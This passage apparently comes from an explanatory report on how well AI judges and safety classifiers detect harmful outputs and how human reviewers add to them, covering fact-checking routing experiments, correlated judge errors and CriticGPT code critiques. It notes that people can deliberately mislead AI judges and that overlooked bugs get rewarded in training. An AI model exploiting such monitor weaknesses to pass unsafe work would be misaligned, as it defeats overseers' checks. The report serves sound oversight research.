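| LlamaGuard3-8B, a safety classifier | about 0 |

In the debate setup, one copy of the model argues that the response is unsafe, another defends it, and a third decides. The specialised classifiers did worst here but the one in Gao's test did best, so a developer can't safely choose a judge by its type.

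GPT-4o's score may be somewhat too high. One person first rated each response from 1 to 10. If the ratings from that person, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model spanned more than two points, two more people reviewed the case without seeing the AI scores. People assigned every final label, but when the first person and both AI judges made the same mistake, no one reviewed the case, and the mistake counted as agreement between GPT-4o and the human label.

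### Validations with high agreement

In some checks, AI judges agreed with people much more often. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a language-model judge in a system for finding and repairing safety failures. Three security researchers labelled 100 randomly sampled prompts and responses, and they agreed with all of the judge's "safe" verdicts and, on average, 96% of its "unsafe" ones. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) tested models that answer from retrieved documents, and two people checked 100 verdicts by its judge, Claude Opus 4.7. The judge agreed with them on 96% and 95% of cases, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (97%).

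These results and the near-chance ones can both be correct, and the choice of cases probably explains much of the gap. The HarmBench classifier, for example, was right on 90% of Gao's 596 responses, but on only 45% and 58% of the two groups of outputs above. The researchers drew the harder set only from outputs that another judge had flagged, which removed most of the obvious refusals, and then balanced it. The safe cases in the ARES sample, by contrast, were explicit refusals, which are easy to recognise.

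Suppose an AI judge labels 1,000 responses, of which 800 are obvious and 200 are contested. If it gets 99% of the obvious ones and 55% of the contested ones right, its overall accuracy is about 90%. Validating it on a random sample would give roughly that figure, while validating it only on the contested cases would give 55%. The lower figure is more useful to a developer deciding whether to add human reviewers, because most of the errors they could correct are in the contested cases.

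The type of attack also matters. ARES uses fluent prompts with a plausible persona and purpose. Its developers say it doesn't cover attacks that append strings of adversarial text, which *A Coin Flip for Safety* does include. Attack type can't be the whole explanation, though, because the judges also got outputs from simple requests wrong. People can also mislead AI judges on purpose, so a judge's accuracy on ordinary outputs may not hold against someone trying to get past it.

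The judges in the better validations also had some advantages. Claude Opus 4.7 is far more capable than the small models Gao tested, and it compared each response with a summary of the expected unsafe answer, which is easier than deciding from scratch whether a response is harmful. A developer can write such summaries for known test questions, but not for failures nobody has anticipated.

A judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how common harmful responses are. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful responses and flags 5% of sound ones. If half of 1,000 responses are harmful, it catches 450 and raises 25 false alarms, so its precision is 95%. If only 20 are harmful, it catches 18 and raises 49 false alarms, so its precision is 27%. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) reports a real example from a Chinese-language test with 35,508 responses. The safety classifier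 WildGuard flagged only 3.13% of safe responses, yet 35% of its flags were false alarms. Another classifier, PolyGuard, flagged 68.88% of the safe responses. AI models helped produce the reference labels for this test and experts audited samples of them, so the exact figures are less reliable than those from fully human labels.

### Why more AI judges may not replace a person

A developer who distrusts one AI judge could add eight more and take a vote. As with a human panel, shared mistakes limit the gain. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured by how much for nine models from seven model families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 items, each with labels from 100 people, and treated the most common label as correct. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

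effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With uncorrelated errors, nine judges are worth nine votes, and with identical errors they are worth one. The measured correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

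The nine judges' vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine judges with the same individual error patterns but independent mistakes would have been right on about 94%. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% expected if their mistakes were independent. Giving the more accurate judges more weight barely helped.

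The sentence task is ambiguous, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't share. But the pattern was the same when the judges chose the better of two answers and the correct choice was fixed in advance. On that task, the nine judges were worth 2.0 votes, and the panel was 92.7% accurate, compared with 95.5% for the best single model.

Newer models don't seem to be more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, and found that together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. On 300 pairs of answers from a safety dataset, the models averaged 71% accuracy individually, and their majority vote was 68% accurate. Combining six frontier models with five small open ones raised the total to 3.1 independent votes, so developers can get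 some independence by using more varied AI judges, but accuracy was still only 71%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports similar evidence for judges that assess harm. When all the other judges were wrong about an output, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%. A developer who took agreement among the judges as a sign of safety would have been most confident in some of the worst verdicts.

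Adding a person could help more than adding a tenth model if the person's errors overlap less with the models' errors, as they did in the image-sorting experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. Kohli estimated that ten human labellers are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the nine models. This comparison favours people, because the human majority defines the correct answer and any mistake most of them share counts as correct. It also measures how much people's errors overlap with one another's, not with an AI judge's.

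### When the human label is the yardstick

Studies that score AI judges against human labels can't measure how much a human reviewer would add, because the human label always counts as correct. This sets P(human right) to 100%, so the risk is zero and the opportunity equals the AI judge's error rate, which would be 9.9% for the HarmBench classifier on Gao's data. Sending every case to people would appear to raise accuracy from 90.1% to 100%, but only because the study defines a correct verdict as one that matches the human label.

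Human reviewers sometimes disagree with each other. The two experts who labelled responses for *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* had a kappa of 0.69, and Timm and colleagues' annotators had a kappa of 0.80. If two reviewers give opposite verdicts on the same response, at least one is wrong by whatever standard the study finally adopts. Reviewers who agree may also both be wrong, which agreement figures can't show.

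Reference labels often get more care than routine review. Gao's labels were decided by a majority vote of three people. Timm and colleagues relabelled every case where the judge disagreed with the first human label, without showing the relabellers the earlier verdicts. A reviewer who reads hundreds of outputs alone may be considerably less accurate. To measure what such a reviewer adds, researchers need to have ordinary reviewers and the AI judge decide the same cases, then score both against labels that neither produced.

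## The 2024 Google DeepMind experiments on fact-checking

Jain and colleagues had ordinary reviewers and an AI judge check the same 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, and scored both against labels that neither had produced. Their results are the best-known evidence that people can improve on an AI judge that is more accurate than they are. Adding reviewers to the AI judge raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points when the reviewers worked without help, and by 3.6 points in the best arrangement the researchers tried.

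Bridgers (2024) outlined the set-up of the experiments in *Scalable Oversight*, a July 2024 talk, but had no results to share yet. On December 24, 2024, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues published a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that explained routing and assistance without giving figures. The full paper followed in October 2025. The researchers later revised it, but the results of the last wave of experiments are the same in both versions.

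In August 2026, Bloomberg reported on Jain's new nonprofit, Sampura Research, and credited this work with better detection of "vulnerabilities". Other outlets carried the report, including Deccan Chronicle, which titled it *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026). The report fairly called the advantage over AI alone modest, but it dated the paper to 2024 instead of 2025. The researchers measured accuracy, not recall, so the study doesn't directly show that the hybrid judge caught more false sentences.

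### The sentences and the reviewers

The sentences came from answers that Gemini gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024, when Google still called the app Bard. Reviewers saw the whole answer but judged only one sentence in it. In an example the researchers made up, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the sentence to check is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." The reviewer has to look back to find that the elements are phosphorus and nitrogen, and then check whether the claim is true.

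Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict became the reference label. If any of the three thought a sentence contained nothing to check, the researchers dropped it. The set is therefore somewhat cleaner than the text a judge would face in practice.

Bridgers explained that the team chose fact-checking because it is already hard for people and has more objective answers than questions of taste or quality. The team also wanted an AI judge that was stronger than the human reviewers but weaker than experts. This setup imitates a future in which AI systems are better than their human supervisors, but experts today can still supply the right answers.

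The researchers recruited reviewers from Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks, and selected them for general competence, not for skill at fact-checking. Each person completed a tutorial, had to answer every question on a short quiz correctly, and spent the rest of an hour checking sentences with online research. A sentence counted as accurate only if every claim in it was accurate. Reviewers could also answer that a sentence contained no factual claims, but the researchers scored this answer as an error.

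### How the AI judge reached a verdict

The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had fine-tuned on fact-checks written out step by step by skilled people. It went through the same steps for every sentence. One of the paper's examples concerns strawberries as a source of vitamin C:

1. The AI splits the sentence into separate factual claims. Here they are that strawberries contain vitamin C, and that the amount is a significant part of what a person needs each day.
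2. It searches the web for material that supports or contradicts each claim. Each query returns about five results, and the AI keeps searching until it has enough to decide.
3. It selects the most relevant quotations as evidence. These have to match the text of the search results word for word.
4. It explains what the evidence implies for each claim and rates the claim. One source puts an adult's daily need at 40 mg and another reports 58.8 mg in 100 grams of strawberries, so the AI rates both claims accurate.
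5. It rates the whole sentence, which is accurate only if all its claims are.

A single run yields a verdict but no confidence score, so the researchers ran the procedure 50 times on each sentence. Language models choose their words partly at random, so separate runs can make different searches and reach different verdicts. A program discarded runs with formatting faults, which left about 33 per sentence on average. The most common verdict among these became the AI judge's verdict, and the level of agreement became its confidence:

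confidence = valid runs that gave the majority verdict / all valid runs

In practice the AI used only two overall verdicts, accurate and inaccurate, so its confidence was always between 0.5 and 1. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.62. If 20 of 33 runs rate a sentence accurate, the confidence is 0.61 and the sentence goes to people. If 21 runs do, the confidence is 0.64 and the AI decides.

The AI's accuracy of 87.7% therefore already includes a vote over dozens of attempts. Because confidence is measured by agreement among runs, a wrong verdict gets a confidence of 1 if the model misreads a source in the same way every time.

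### Routing the uncertain sentences

In the first wave of experiments, the reviewers checked all 1,918 sentences without assistance. Each sentence received 5.3 ratings on average, and the researchers took the majority verdict, counting ties as "inaccurate". They could then calculate how accurate a hybrid judge would have been at any threshold. At a threshold of 0.62, people would decide 280 sentences and the AI would decide the other 1,638. The figures below for the larger group were calculated by subtraction.

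| AI confidence | Sentences | AI right | Human majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The AI was right on about 169 of the 280 uncertain sentences, and the human majority was right on about 200. Those 30 or so extra correct verdicts account for the whole rise in accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The rise was statistically significant (p = 0.012), meaning a gap this large would appear about 1% of the time if routing had no effect.

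Routing worked because the sentences that were hard for the AI were less difficult for people. The AI's accuracy was about 32 points lower in the uncertain group than in the confident one, while the human majority's was only about 11 points lower.

The paper's appendix gives the human majority's accuracy in this experiment as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, without explaining the difference. The AI judge's accuracy was higher than both figures.

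The net gain of 30 doesn't show how many of the AI's correct verdicts reviewers made wrong. A later group of unassisted reviewers, scored individually, was right on 61.5% of the uncertain sentences that the AI got wrong, but wrong on 28.7% of those it got right. One such reviewer deciding all 280 uncertain sentences would correct about 68 of the AI's errors and spoil about 49 of its correct verdicts, for a gain of about 19 sentences, or one percentage point overall. The first-wave panel was worth having, but it needed roughly 1,500 ratings for its 30 extra correct verdicts, or about 50 ratings for each.

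Sending more sentences to the panel would not have helped. Routing beat the AI alone only at thresholds below 0.74. At about that threshold, the panel would have decided roughly 300 more sentences, and the AI did so much better than the panel on those that the gain from routing would have disappeared.

### What happened when reviewers saw the AI's work

In the second wave, the researchers tested whether the AI judge could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. There was reason to doubt this because the AI was less accurate than people on these sentences, but even a run that ended in the wrong verdict might have found a useful web page.

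The researchers ran ten experiments, each with a separate group of people. One group worked without assistance, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output in a box with a warning that it could be misleading. The accuracy figures are averages for individual reviewers on the 280 uncertain sentences. Over-reliance here means reviewers did significantly worse than the unassisted group on sentences where the AI's verdict was wrong.

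| What reviewers saw | Accuracy | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | – |
| Search results | 68.7% | No |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | No |
| Overall verdict | No significant change | Not significant |
| Overall verdict and confidence | No significant change | Yes |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | Yes |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | No significant change | Yes |
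| Two other combinations, without a verdict | No significant change | Not significant |
| Debate between two opposing fact-checks | 64.9% | No |

Only search results with quoted evidence significantly improved reviewers' performance over working alone. Separating the sentences the AI judged correctly from those it got wrong shows why the fuller displays did not.

| | Reviewers right where the AI was right | Reviewers right where the AI was wrong |
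|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the overall accuracy of 69.8%. When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they agreed with it more often, whether it was right or wrong. On the 280 sentences, this would add about 25 correct answers where the AI was right and remove about 18 where it was wrong, for a net gain of about 7. Quoted evidence added fewer correct answers where the AI was right, but it didn't reduce them where the AI was wrong.

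A reviewer who sees only quotations still has to decide what they imply, so they can draw the right conclusion from a good source even if the AI drew the wrong one. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict gives the reviewer a ready-made conclusion, including any mistake in it. Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence was sometimes sound even when the verdict was wrong, but they couldn't check how often because they scored only the final verdicts. Selecting the quotations also seems to matter, because a list of search results alone barely helped.

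Showing reviewers a confidence score with the verdict did not make them careful enough. They over-relied on the verdict even though the confidence was 62% or less for all 280 sentences. Showing the verdict alone had an effect in the same direction. That effect was not statistically significant, but this does not show that bare verdicts are safe.

People also ignored good advice. Even with the most persuasive displays, they were wrong on about one in seven sentences where the AI was right. In a separate online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, likewise found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own information. Their participants also made less effort when they saw a confident prediction. Lower effort can't fully explain the DeepMind results, because reviewers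 there spent longer on each sentence with every form of assistance than without it. Some of that time presumably went on reading the extra material. For a developer, the extra time made each review more expensive.

### The one-turn debate

Debate is a proposed method of oversight in which AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides. The DeepMind researchers used a one-turn version, in which neither side could answer the other. From the AI judge's 50 runs, they took the best fact-check that concluded "accurate" and the best that concluded "inaccurate", and showed reviewers both, with their evidence, reasoning and verdicts.

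Reviewers in this condition scored 64.9%, compared with 67.3% for people working alone, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They showed no over-reliance, since the AI endorsed both answers. But they did no better where the AI's own verdict was right, and may have ignored the material, which was twice as long as the next longest display. Nobody had trained the model to argue for a given side.

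The result is only weak evidence against debate in general, because reviewers in this study could look up the same web pages as the AI. In earlier experiments that Jain and colleagues review, debate helped mainly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

### Would better-paid reviewers rely on the AI less?

The researchers also repeated three of the conditions with a bonus. Anyone who rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% right earned double the usual pay for the hour. If over-reliance came from laziness, the bonus should have reduced it.

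Even with the bonus, reviewers who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse than unassisted reviewers on sentences the AI got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 67.1% with the bonus and 69.8% without it. The bonus did seem to help unassisted reviewers with the hardest cases, as their accuracy on sentences the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, which was only just significant (p = 0.049). With the bonus, the gap in overall accuracy between reviewers who saw quoted evidence (72.4%) and unassisted reviewers (68.9%) was no longer significant.

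This makes the benefit of quoted evidence look less certain, and the statistical support for it was already limited. Quoted evidence was the best of nine kinds of assistance, with a p-value of 0.023. If none of the nine had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one p-value that low. The tests shared a baseline, so that figure is approximate, but a single significant result out of nine needs to be replicated.

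### How the hybrid reached 91.3%

The second wave produced too few ratings per sentence for useful majority votes. The researchers therefore reran the quoted-evidence condition on a larger scale, let everyone from the earlier experiments take part, and collected 6.4 ratings per sentence. Individual reviewers were right on 75.1% of the 280 uncertain sentences, and the majority vote was right on 84.5%.

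When this panel decided the uncertain sentences and the AI decided the rest, the hybrid judge's accuracy was 91.3%. The routing formula gives nearly the same accuracy. People decided 14.6% of the sentences and were 24 points more accurate than the AI on them, which works out to an overall gain of about 3.5 points.

The paper compares this with the 89.3% from the first wave and finds the two-point difference highly significant (p = 0.001). The difference could come from the quoted evidence, from the second panel's larger number of ratings per sentence, or from experience, since many of its members may have done the task before. A significance test can't separate these causes. Separating them required experienced reviewers who worked without assistance, and the researchers recruited some in the third wave.

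### Practice and the disappearing benefit of assistance

The third wave again covered all 1,918 sentences and was open to people from the earlier waves. Unassisted reviewers averaged 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first wave. They scored 74.1% on the uncertain sentences, compared with 67.3% for unassisted reviewers in the second wave. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice on this task and on fact-checking tasks for other teams. Better reviewers may also have been more likely to return.

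Whatever the cause, the 74.1% reached without assistance is close to the 75.1% that individual reviewers reached with quoted evidence in the follow-up experiment. The hybrid results from the third wave, which all use the threshold of 0.62, show that the evidence now added little.

| Who decided the 280 uncertain sentences | Hybrid accuracy | Gain over AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| First wave: unassisted panel | 89.3% | 1.6 points |
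| Follow-up: panel with quoted evidence | 91.3% | 3.6 points |
| Third wave: one unassisted reviewer | 89.7% | 2.0 points |
| Third wave: unassisted panel | 90.3% | 2.6 points |
| Third wave: panel with quoted evidence | 90.5% | 2.8 points |
| Third wave: panel with evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% | 1.6 points |
| Third wave: panel with all of these and confidence | 88.9% | 1.2 points |

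The third wave offers the fairest comparison of panels with and without quoted evidence, because both had 3.6 ratings per sentence and worked under the same conditions. The difference was 0.2 points, or about four sentences in 1,918. So practice and the larger panel could account for most of the two-point gain that earlier seemed to come from the evidence. The data don't show how much each contributed.

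Showing reviewers everything, including verdicts and confidence, lowered their individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% without any assistance to 70.0% (p = 0.004). The hybrid still beat the AI alone, because the AI's accuracy on those sentences was only 60.5%, but the hybrid would have done better with unassisted reviewers.

The researchers also tried matching the type of assistance to the AI's confidence, showing people quoted evidence where confidence was lowest and fuller displays where it was moderate. This was no better than using a single type of assistance, because the AI alone was more accurate than assisted people at the higher confidence levels. Assisted people who checked every sentence were also less accurate than the AI alone.

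For a developer, the finding on routing is more reliable than the one on assistance. Routing improved results with inexperienced reviewers and improved them more with experienced ones. In the third wave, one experienced reviewer per sentence did slightly better than the first wave's panel of five. The benefit of assistance depended on who was using it. A display that helps new reviewers may be useless or harmful a few months later, so a developer would need to keep testing it against unassisted review.

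### A small gain or a large one?

The AI judge alone was wrong on 12.3% of sentences, or about 236 of them. The first-wave panel lowered the error rate by 1.6 percentage points to 10.7%, about 13% fewer errors than the AI alone. The panel with quoted evidence lowered it by 3.6 points to 8.7%, about 29% fewer errors than the AI alone.

A developer who wants cleaner training labels may care that more than a quarter of the errors are gone, while one with a review budget needs to know how many verdicts will change. For 100,000 similar sentences, the first arrangement would correct a net 1,600 verdicts and require about 78,000 human ratings. The second would correct about 3,600 and require about 94,000 ratings.

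Routing only some sentences to reviewers also limited how much they could improve accuracy. The AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it decided alone, more than half of all its errors. Even perfect reviewers would have left those errors in place, so the maximum possible accuracy was about 93.5%. The panel with quoted evidence closed about 60% of the gap between the AI's accuracy and that maximum. By that standard the reviewers did well, and most of the remaining errors were in sentences they never saw.

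### How far the result carries

The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave one of the best results on the same 1,918 sentences they used to report the gain. Picking the best of many thresholds favours those that did well on this set by chance, so the gain on new sentences would probably be somewhat smaller. Researchers usually guard against this by choosing the threshold on one part of the data and measuring the gain on another, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge they didn't do.

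The problem probably doesn't invalidate the result. A range of other thresholds also gave gains, and gains appeared again at 0.62 in the third wave, which used fresh human ratings. However, the third wave reused the same sentences and AI verdicts. If the AI happened to be unusually bad on these 280 sentences, the later experiments benefited from that too.

Another limit is that the reviewers were crowdworkers. Professional fact-checkers might have corrected many more of the AI's errors, but this study couldn't have measured that fairly, because trained fact-checkers supplied the reference labels. The researchers also didn't compare people with a different AI judge on the uncertain sentences. The study's AI judge was built on a model from early 2024, and a stronger model would leave fewer errors for people to correct.

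The study also covers only one kind of task, a limit that Xu and colleagues, some of whom worked on it, point out in their later tests on a wider range of tasks. In the discussion under the forum post, Bridgers and colleagues make a separate argument for human review. They say people will always be needed to confirm that an AI's actions fit human values, because people are the source of those values. A reader replied that an AI that could predict a human committee's decisions well enough wouldn't need the committee to meet. The study's results can't settle that dispute, because the truth of a factual claim, such as whether phosphorus feeds algae, doesn't depend on anyone's values.

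The headline results are all accuracies, which is the most important gap for a developer who wants to catch failures. The 30 extra correct verdicts from the first-wave panel could be any mix of false sentences caught and false alarms removed.

Suppose 20% of the sentences, about 384, were inaccurate (an invented figure). If all 30 extra correct verdicts were on inaccurate sentences that the AI had passed, recall would rise by about 8 points. If all 30 were on accurate sentences that the AI had wrongly flagged, recall wouldn't change. Recall would fall if the panel cleared 40 false alarms but passed 10 inaccurate sentences that the AI had caught. Accuracy would rise by 1.6 points in all three cases.

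## Experiments on finding bugs in code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to review code that ChatGPT had written. They compared its reviews with those of paid programmers, some working alone and some starting from CriticGPT's review. Unlike DeepMind's accuracy figures, their results separate bugs caught from false alarms.

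CriticGPT was a version of GPT-4, and current models are far better at finding bugs, so its scores are out of date. How people changed its output is still informative.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model based on contractors' ratings of its answers. A contractor who overlooks a bug rewards the model for writing it. OpenAI designed CriticGPT to help contractors notice more bugs by writing a critique, a set of comments on quoted pieces of the code. In one example, a user wanted a function that opened files only inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT wrote that files in a folder named "/safedir-old", for example, would also pass the check. It also exaggerated the severity of other issues in the same code.

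### How OpenAI trained the critic

To get code with known bugs, the researchers had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one as if they had just caught it in a review. They also asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, even for the research team.

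The same contractor then rated four critiques of the altered code. Three came from models, and the fourth was the contractor's own bug descriptions. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the contractors' overall rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Planting the bugs made the critiques easier to rate. Someone reading a critique of unfamiliar code may be unable to tell whether an obscure claim is true, or what the critique has left out. Raters agreed more often on which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests. However, CriticGPT learned from the kinds of bugs contractors thought to plant. Without the search step described below, it tended to omit types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

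### Longer critiques and invented bugs

A critique with more claims is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a search procedure. The program forces the model to start a comment by quoting some of the code, and samples four versions. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest and forces a further comment onto each, again in four versions. After four rounds there are 28 candidate critiques (4 + 8 + 8 + 8), and the program picks the one with the highest total:

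total = reward model's score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.0 and one with five comments has a score of 0.7. With a bonus of 0.05 per comment, the shorter critique scores higher, at 1.10 to 0.95. With a bonus of 0.2, the longer one scores higher, at 1.7 to 1.4. A developer can therefore change the bonus to make the critic flag more or fewer problems without retraining it, like moving a classifier's threshold. The standard version of CriticGPT averaged four comments.

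### Contractors, the critic and teams

The contractors came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers and had a median of five years' experience with Python, the language of the test code. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per answer. Some wrote their critiques from scratch. In the team condition, the form already contained CriticGPT's critique, and contractors could edit it, delete comments or add their own.

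One set of test cases contained bugs that contractors had planted, and the other contained bugs that ChatGPT had produced naturally and an earlier rater had caught. The natural bugs were less severe on average and easier for people to find. The second set left out natural bugs that earlier raters had missed, so it couldn't show how much CriticGPT would help with those.

Other contractors then compared four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing who or what had written them. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions:

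- whether it included the known bug;
- whether it was comprehensive, meaning that it left out no clear and severe problem;
- whether it contained a nitpick, a complaint too trivial to be useful;
- whether it contained a hallucinated bug, meaning a problem that didn't exist.

Finding the known bug and being comprehensive are close to recall, while avoiding nitpicks and hallucinated bugs is closer to precision.

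CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors working alone. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, followed by their unfamiliarity with particular software libraries and then the difficulty of the bugs. The results for contractors working with CriticGPT come from the natural bugs.

| | Comprehensiveness | Nitpicks and hallucinated bugs | Preferred to contractors alone |
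|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors alone | Lowest | Fewest | – |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most | 62.8% |
| Contractors with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between | 60.4% |

Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the company's public summary, opens by reporting that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time. This doesn't show that the people added anything, because CriticGPT alone did at least as well against the same unassisted contractors. It outperformed them 62.8% of the time, compared with 60.4% for people with its help, a difference within the margin of error.

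### Why people mostly improved precision

The researchers recorded what contractors did with the comments on the form. The contractors kept many comments unchanged and deleted many others, but they edited fewer and seldom added their own. Deleting a false comment raises precision, but only a new comment can catch a bug that the AI missed. The contractors therefore worked much like reviewers who see only what an AI judge has flagged, though they were free to look further.

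An independent experiment from the same year suggests why human reviewers added so little. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of small programs in which the researchers had planted 48 problems. Developers did some reviews with no help, some with a review written by GPT-4, and some with a review that listed every planted problem and that the researchers presented as machine-written.

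Developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised. Those working without help commented on widely varying parts of the code, but those who started from a review mostly stayed with the places it pointed to. With GPT-4's review, developers reported more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. Even the complete review didn't save them time, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

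A pre-filled review can therefore make a person's misses more like the AI's, which, in the theory above, raises the covariance of their errors and shrinks the opportunity. A developer who wants people to catch additional bugs should probably have them read the code before seeing the AI's comments. Neither experiment tested that order, and inexperienced reviewers would lose some of the guidance that makes them more thorough.

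### Did the team beat the critic?

McAleese and colleagues write that teams "move beyond the model-only frontier". Jain and colleagues, reviewing the same study, write that CriticGPT "could not help the human-AI team exceed the AI's own performance". Both statements fit the results, because they refer to different measures. Some invented figures for 100 answers with one bug each show how:

| | Bugs caught | False claims |
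|---|---|---|
| Critic, short critiques | 65 | 30 |
| Critic, long critiques | 80 | 60 |
| Team starting from the long critiques | 79 | 40 |

Jain and colleagues compare the team with the critic writing long critiques, and the team catches no more bugs. The frontier is the line through the critic's results at different length settings, with bugs caught plotted against false claims. If that line is straight between the short and long settings, the critic alone would catch about 70 bugs at 40 false claims. The team catches 79 at that level, so it lies beyond the frontier.

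The relevant comparison depends on how much harm false claims do. If a developer can check claims automatically, such as by running a test for each reported bug, the long critiques alone are nearly as good and much cheaper. False claims do more damage if they go straight into training data. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance between finding bugs and avoiding false claims would train the best model, because testing this would have required a separate training run for each setting.

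The comparison should also include the reviewers' time. Reviewing 100 answers at 50 minutes each takes about 83 hours. In the invented example, the team removes 20 false claims, so removing each one takes about four hours of human work. An engineer who could dismiss a false claim in ten minutes would save time overall by reading the unfiltered critiques.

The raters who judged whether critiques were comprehensive came from the same pool as the reviewers. A severe bug that neither the raters nor the critics recognised would not have lowered any score. McAleese and colleagues avoided this problem in a smaller experiment with competition programming tasks, where automatic tests determined which solutions worked. Contractors saw one working and one failing solution and had 20 minutes to choose between them without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help them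 significantly.

The critic looked more useful on answers that people had already approved. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer had a substantial fault. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The two groups of answers differed, since the first included only those in which the critic had reported a problem, and OpenAI acknowledges that hallucinated bugs sometimes caused contractors to make labelling mistakes. Still, the critic probably helped people find real faults that another unassisted check would have missed.

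### Routing uncertain code to an expert

A developer can send human reviewers only the code the AI is unsure about, instead of showing them the AI's comments. Farr, Talty and colleagues presented such a system in *Expert-in-the-Loop Systems* at the 2025 Winter Simulation Conference. They asked GPT-4o whether each of 1,096 Python functions had a security vulnerability, and about 10% did. They measured the model's confidence as the gap between the log probabilities of its two most likely answers.

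They tried one prompt with no examples, one with ten examples of assorted weaknesses, and one with two examples of the specific weakness under investigation. They tested the last prompt on only 606 functions. For each prompt, they calculated F1 after an expert reviewed a random share of the functions, and again after an expert reviewed an equal share chosen for low confidence.

| Share sent to the expert | No examples: random / least confident | Assorted examples: random / least confident | Matching examples: random / least confident |
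|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.151 | 0.183 | 0.206 |
| 10% | 0.193 / 0.193 | 0.273 / 0.291 | 0.292 / 0.364 |
| 25% | 0.244 / 0.266 | 0.372 / 0.457 | 0.484 / 0.550 |
| 50% | 0.400 / 0.399 | 0.588 / 0.771 | 0.581 / 0.761 |
| 75% | 0.640 / 0.601 | 0.815 / 0.935 | 0.851 / 0.926 |

The paper describes these scores as averages over vulnerable and safe code, but they look more like F1 for vulnerable code alone, because a coin flip would score about 0.40 on the average and about 0.17 on vulnerable code. Under either reading, GPT-4o was a very weak judge before the expert intervened.

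Farr and colleagues simulated an expert who classified every function correctly, rather than using a real one, and they describe the results as an upper limit. Sending a case to a perfect reviewer can only help, so the rising scores don't show whether real human review would improve on the AI.

With assorted examples in the prompt, sending the least confident quarter of the verdicts to the expert raised F1 by 0.274, while sending a random quarter raised it by 0.189. About 70% of the improvement therefore came from having a perfect expert review a quarter of the code, however that quarter was chosen. Without examples, routing by confidence was no better overall than random selection, as expected, since the confidence score barely separated right verdicts from wrong ones.

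A fallible expert would change the results considerably. A quarter of the functions is 274, of which perhaps 27 are vulnerable. An analyst who is right 80% of the time on both kinds of code would miss about 5 of those 27 and wrongly flag about 49 of the 247 safe functions, so fewer than a third of the analyst's flags would be real vulnerabilities.

### What people add to newer code reviewers

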